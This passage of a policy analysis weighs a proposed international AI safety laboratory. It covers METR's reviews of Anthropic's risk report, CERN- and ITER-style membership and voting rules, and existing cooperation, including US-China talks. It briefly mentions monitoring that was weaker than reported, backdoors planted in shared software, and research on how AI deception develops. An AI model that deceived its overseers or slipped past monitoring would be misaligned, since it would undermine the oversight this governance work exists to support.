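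Later reviews show how private material can change an assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of Anthropic's August report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

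In November METR published further work based on much wider access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said that the overall factor had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

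METR had wider access, but it could not publish everything it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Being able to disclose this much would be a reasonable minimum for the Project, but secrecy would harm the Project more than an evaluator, because other researchers and developers could hardly trust or repeat a method without seeing the main evidence for it.

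Gyges considers the arrangement inadequate because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The Project could hire more people and adopt stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but a company could still revoke its access unless a contract or law prevented this.

Even a government institute may lack the power to demand access to companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is not a regulator and has tested companies' models under voluntary agreements. Its advantage over a private evaluator is its expertise and standing. Chatham House questions how meaningful companies' voluntary commitments to give researchers access will be without legal requirements, and mentions aerospace as an industry where companies must share safety information.

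Governments can also end access that a company is willing to give. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, but a contract with the company would not have protected the Project's access during those 19 days. An international laboratory would be especially exposed to such controls because many of its staff would not be citizens of the country imposing them. The Project's founders should therefore seek a standing export licence from the United States before they choose a site or promise researchers access to American models.

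### Early signs of failure

Late access would be one of the first signs that the Project was failing. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, 97 days after that date. That delay may be tolerable in a review of a company's reasoning, but a test meant to influence a release has to be done before the release. The Project could record the number of days between a company's first internal use of a model and the Project's first experiment on it.

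The project could also record how many of its experiments use a company's most capable model, and how many use an older one because the company refused access to anything newer. Counting these refusals is more informative than counting every experiment that uses an older model, because some work needs only older models.

A laboratory can fill 95% of its posts while the people meant to lead its research have all gone to companies. The founders should count senior vacancies separately and ask candidates who decline senior posts whether the reason was pay, computing power or access to models.

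Company vetoes are the easiest failure to hide because readers cannot notice a study that never appeared. If a company can leave silently, as in METR's pilot, readers may not know that it took part. The Project could publish a yearly list of the access it requested, what each company provided and when, and how many findings each one delayed, redacted or blocked. A company that refused to be listed would probably not accept an unwelcome finding either.

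## Choosing members and rules

Companies control access to the models, but the Project's founders would decide who may join, what each member pays and how members vote. The founders could copy some of their rules from CERN and ITER.

### Rules the Project could take from CERN

CERN has grown from 12 member states to 25, according to its *Our Member States*. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state has one vote in the Council, which sets policy, approves research programmes and appoints the director-general. Members share the costs in proportion to their average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. On CERN's scale for 2026, their contributions total CHF 1.23 billion, of which Germany pays 20.4% and Estonia 0.2%. Associate members add about CHF 44 million.

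One vote per state gives small contributors a good deal of power over large ones. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which means 17 states if all 25 vote. The 17 smallest contributors pay 22.7% of the total, so in principle they could pass a budget against the eight countries that pay the other 77.3%. The United States might well refuse such terms if it were paying for most of the Project's chips. The founders could instead require that the members voting for a budget make up two-thirds of the membership and pay two-thirds of the costs. But any member paying more than a third of the costs could then block the budget by itself.

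The income formula would also produce lopsided bills. If the Project cost $300 million a year and one member had 60% of the group's income, that member would owe $180 million. CERN's Council can cap a member's share, but a 25% cap here would reduce that bill to $75 million and raise the other members' combined bill from $120 million to $225 million.

CERN's rule for latecomers would help reduce free-riding. A country that joins late pays towards equipment that earlier members have already bought, and CERN uses the money to lower those members' bills. This means a country saves less by waiting. The Project would need to lower this charge as its chips aged, or newcomers would be paying for obsolete machines.

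CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and forbids work for military requirements. The publication rule would suit the Project's safety findings, with exceptions for results that would help an attacker. The military ban would be harder to apply, because a defence ministry would be interested in a test of whether a model can break into a power station's computers, whoever had requested the test. A ban on military funding and classified contracts would be easier to check.

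Another clause lets a CERN member withhold any information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. This exemption causes CERN few problems because its physicists seldom need a government's secrets. At the Project, a government could use the same clause to withhold a model that the Project's researchers had come to study, so the founding agreement would have to list the models and records that members could not withhold.

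The Project should copy two of CERN's lesser-known rules unchanged. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and the director-general may accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. The gift rule would matter more at the Project, where donors might include the companies whose models it studies. Only states can vote at CERN, so it offers no precedent for giving companies a vote. If the Project admits companies as members, it should at least bar them from voting on studies of their own models.

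### What ITER adds

CERN is a poor guide to working with rivals. No Soviet-bloc country joined before 1991. The United States is an observer, and China has only a cooperation agreement. In March 2022, the CERN Council suspended the observer status of JINR, a nuclear research institute near Moscow. ITER, by contrast, has China, Russia and the United States as full members. Europe, as the host, pays almost half of the construction costs, and the other six members split the rest equally (ITER, 2026).

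ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, by having their own industries make components and ship them to France. This keeps public spending at home, which makes it easier to defend, but the parts from every member have to fit together and arrive in the right order.

In 2016, ITER planned to switch on its reactor in 2025 and to begin experiments with its final fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2035. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives a new schedule in which research begins in 2034 and the deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. ITER blamed the delays on the pandemic, difficult components, poor quality control and optimistic planning. Operation at full magnetic energy slipped by three years and the deuterium-tritium experiments by four. The nine-year gap between the first dates in the two schedules overstates the delay, because the test planned for 2025 would have been brief and of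 little scientific value.

ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said the new plan would cost an extra €5 billion, according to Science Business's *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024). A later Science Business report, *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, gives an estimate of €4.2 billion for the European side alone. Europe's 45% share of €5 billion would be only €2.25 billion, so the two estimates probably cover different costs. A project's total cost is hard to establish when most members contribute components instead of money.

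ITER has kept to the new plan so far. It was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025, according to ITER (2025). By July 2026 it had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor chamber, almost six months early, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports.

The Project should be able to avoid most of ITER's delays. Chips are largely interchangeable, so a late shipment would slow some experiments without holding up the rest. Members could still contribute partly in kind, with chips or the time of skilled staff, as long as the agreement valued chips at their market price on delivery. Otherwise a member could meet its quota with old chips.

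The interchangeable parts have a political drawback, however, because members who need one another's components have a reason to stay together after a quarrel. Russia still takes part in ITER despite European sanctions, and Europe continues to rely on Russian expertise and technology, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). By contrast, a member of the Project could take back its chips and leave, and the others could replace the chips.

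The Project would also differ from both institutions in studying commercial products that armies want. This is the main reason choosing members is so difficult.

### Whether rivals can do safety research together

Two of the Project's original proposers, Bengio and Trager, later co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* with Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). The paper identifies four risks of joint research. It could make AI more capable everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. Finally, it could let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

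The first two risks arise from capability spillover, in which safety research has the side effect of making AI systems more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. This method makes models safer but also improves their performance.

Excluding a rival gives only limited protection against spillover. If the Project publishes a training method, Chinese developers can use it whether or not China is a member. Exclusion protects what the Project does not publish, including its models, its computers and the practical knowledge people gain by working together. If a method is too dangerous for a rival to have, the Project has to withhold it from everyone outside or not do the research, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest may sometimes be right.

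They then assess four areas of research against these risks. They consider verification and shared protocols less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used in a training run or whether it trained a model on a particular dataset. This work is unlikely to make models more capable, because it aims to confirm claims rather than improve systems. The parties can also agree in advance what an inspector may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

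Rivals also have a particular reason to develop verification tools together, since neither would trust a tool the other had built alone. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked jointly on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security, or one side might build in a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

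Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for securing model weights. They mostly record what the parties already know, and nobody needs access to another country's models to write them. The political danger is that governments and companies may promote standards that suit their own industries.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can require secret information, such as details of a country's cyber defences. They also depend on techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that both areas include safer topics, such as general testing software and methods for making test results more reliable.

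These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, so they do not show which research would be most valuable. The same features that make a topic safe for rivals may also make it less important to the Project. The shared cluster at the centre of the plan belongs to one of the riskier areas. Two of the Project's main activities, inspecting the inside of models and finding safer ways to train them, are not among the four areas.

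The table applies the four risks to the Project's whole agenda, including the topics that Bucknall and colleagues did not rate.

| Research | Main risk with a rival | Suitable members |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about chips, data centres and training | Inspectors learn about hardware, or one side hides a flaw in the tool | Open to the United States and China |
| Incident definitions, safety standards and reviews of research | Members promote standards that favour their own companies | Open to the United States and China |
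| Making tests more reliable; testing for false or biased answers | Small if each country tests its own models | Open to the United States and China |
| Testing for help with cyberattacks or weapons | Exposes defences and ways to bring out dangerous abilities | Allies |
| Safer training methods | Makes models more capable | Allies, with a review before publication |
| Inspecting the weights of leading models | Theft of the model | Allies, if the company agrees |
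| Running a large computing cluster | Misuse, tampering and conflict with export controls | Allies |

### One institution with two circles of members

A body that included both the United States and China from the start could therefore safely do only the first three kinds of research, while a body of allies could attempt all seven. Allies would also make decisions more easily, but Ho and colleagues, discussing their proposed Governance Organization, warn that such clubs may find it harder to bring in other countries later. Chinese developers and regulators might also distrust methods from a group their country could not join.

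The Project could have both an allied programme with access to companies' models and an open programme for verification and shared protocols. It could adopt rules like CERN's, where members choose which programmes to join, pay only for those, and generally vote only on matters that affect them. The open programme should have its own staff, building and computers, because a rule against sharing information is hard to enforce among people who share an office.

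CERN also requires every existing member to approve a new one. The Project should not copy this rule for the open programme, because one founder could then keep China out indefinitely. A two-thirds vote would be enough for the open programme, while the allied programme could require unanimity to reassure companies.

Governments might not trust this design's separation between the programmes. American officials might fear that Chinese staff would recruit colleagues from the allied side, and Chinese officials might see the open programme as a token gesture. American export controls, meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, would further restrict what the open programme could run, but it could start with small experiments on openly available models, which both countries already have.

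American and Chinese researchers already work together without such an institution. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position in the data Bucknall and colleagues used, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. A joint programme would therefore have people to recruit, but it would have to offer them something they could not get by writing papers together.

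### What countries already do without a laboratory

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a looser form of cooperation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test AI. The first members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

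The network's main joint activity has been testing. In a pilot exercise, its members used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. In 2025 they tested models in several languages and also tested AI agents. Britain and the United States also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. These exercises help institutes compare methods and find out why their results differ, which was one of the Project's promised benefits. They do not require a common site, and an institute can join one test without committing to the next.

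The Alignment Project supplies some of the money. Britain's AI Security Institute launched this research fund in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the fund had grown to about £27 million. It gives researchers grants where they already work, which avoids the cost of moving them, and gives some of them computing power too. But the fund is small. Even at $1.50 to the pound, it totals about $40 million, while the AI Safety Project might spend $300 million a year on AI agents alone.

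Researchers have also made progress on a common agenda. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and produced the first Singapore Consensus. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The Project's leaders would give the same kind of direction, but the Consensus is not binding and has no budget.

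Relations between the American and Chinese governments are at an earlier stage. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could hope to learn the same about the United States, so both have a reason to keep the agenda narrow.

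In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The US and China held their first meeting on AI that month as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the wider talks very successful. In November he said that the countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

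The trade setting gives the talks a regular schedule and senior attendance, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them. The talks could lead to a joint verification programme, but for now they are between officials and have no scientific staff.

Together these arrangements already provide joint tests, grants, common priorities and a channel to China, at a small fraction of CERN's cost. A joint laboratory would add little to the work of sharing protocols and comparing tests. But the existing arrangements lack a large computer that all members can use, permanent staff who answer to the group, and a binding right to study companies' models. These gaps matter most for research that takes years or needs a frontier model, such as finding out how deception develops during training.

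A network could fill some of the gaps without becoming a laboratory. Its members could rent a shared cluster, pay for a permanent team of perhaps 50 people and negotiate with the companies as a group. Binding access would be hardest to obtain, but a new laboratory would face the same difficulty. The founders could strengthen the network first, and create a separate institution only if the institutes' national duties kept pulling staff away from joint work.

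### Signs that the founders chose badly

Slow decisions would suggest that the Project had too many members or had given them too many vetoes. In May 2026 CERN's Council asked its managers to prepare a decision on the next large accelerator, and it hopes to be ready to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Two years is reasonable for a machine that physicists will use for decades, but a safety researcher who waited that long might find that the model they planned to study was no longer in use. The Project should record how long each proposal takes to reach its first experiment, and let the director approve anything below a set cost without a vote.

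A narrow agenda would be harder to notice, because researchers soon stop proposing work that they expect a member to block. Counting vetoes would therefore miss much of the problem. An anonymous annual survey asking researchers which studies they had decided not to propose, and why, would be better. Another sign of a narrow agenda would be if, after three years, the laboratory had spent most of its budget on definitions, standards and literature reviews, which the network could have produced for much less money.

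If the membership were too small, outsiders might ignore the results. The Project could track how many developers and regulators in non-member countries use its tests, and ask those who don't why. If they think a test is inaccurate, the researchers need to improve it. If they accept that it works but will not rely on a foreign group's judgement, the Project should invite them to help design the next test.
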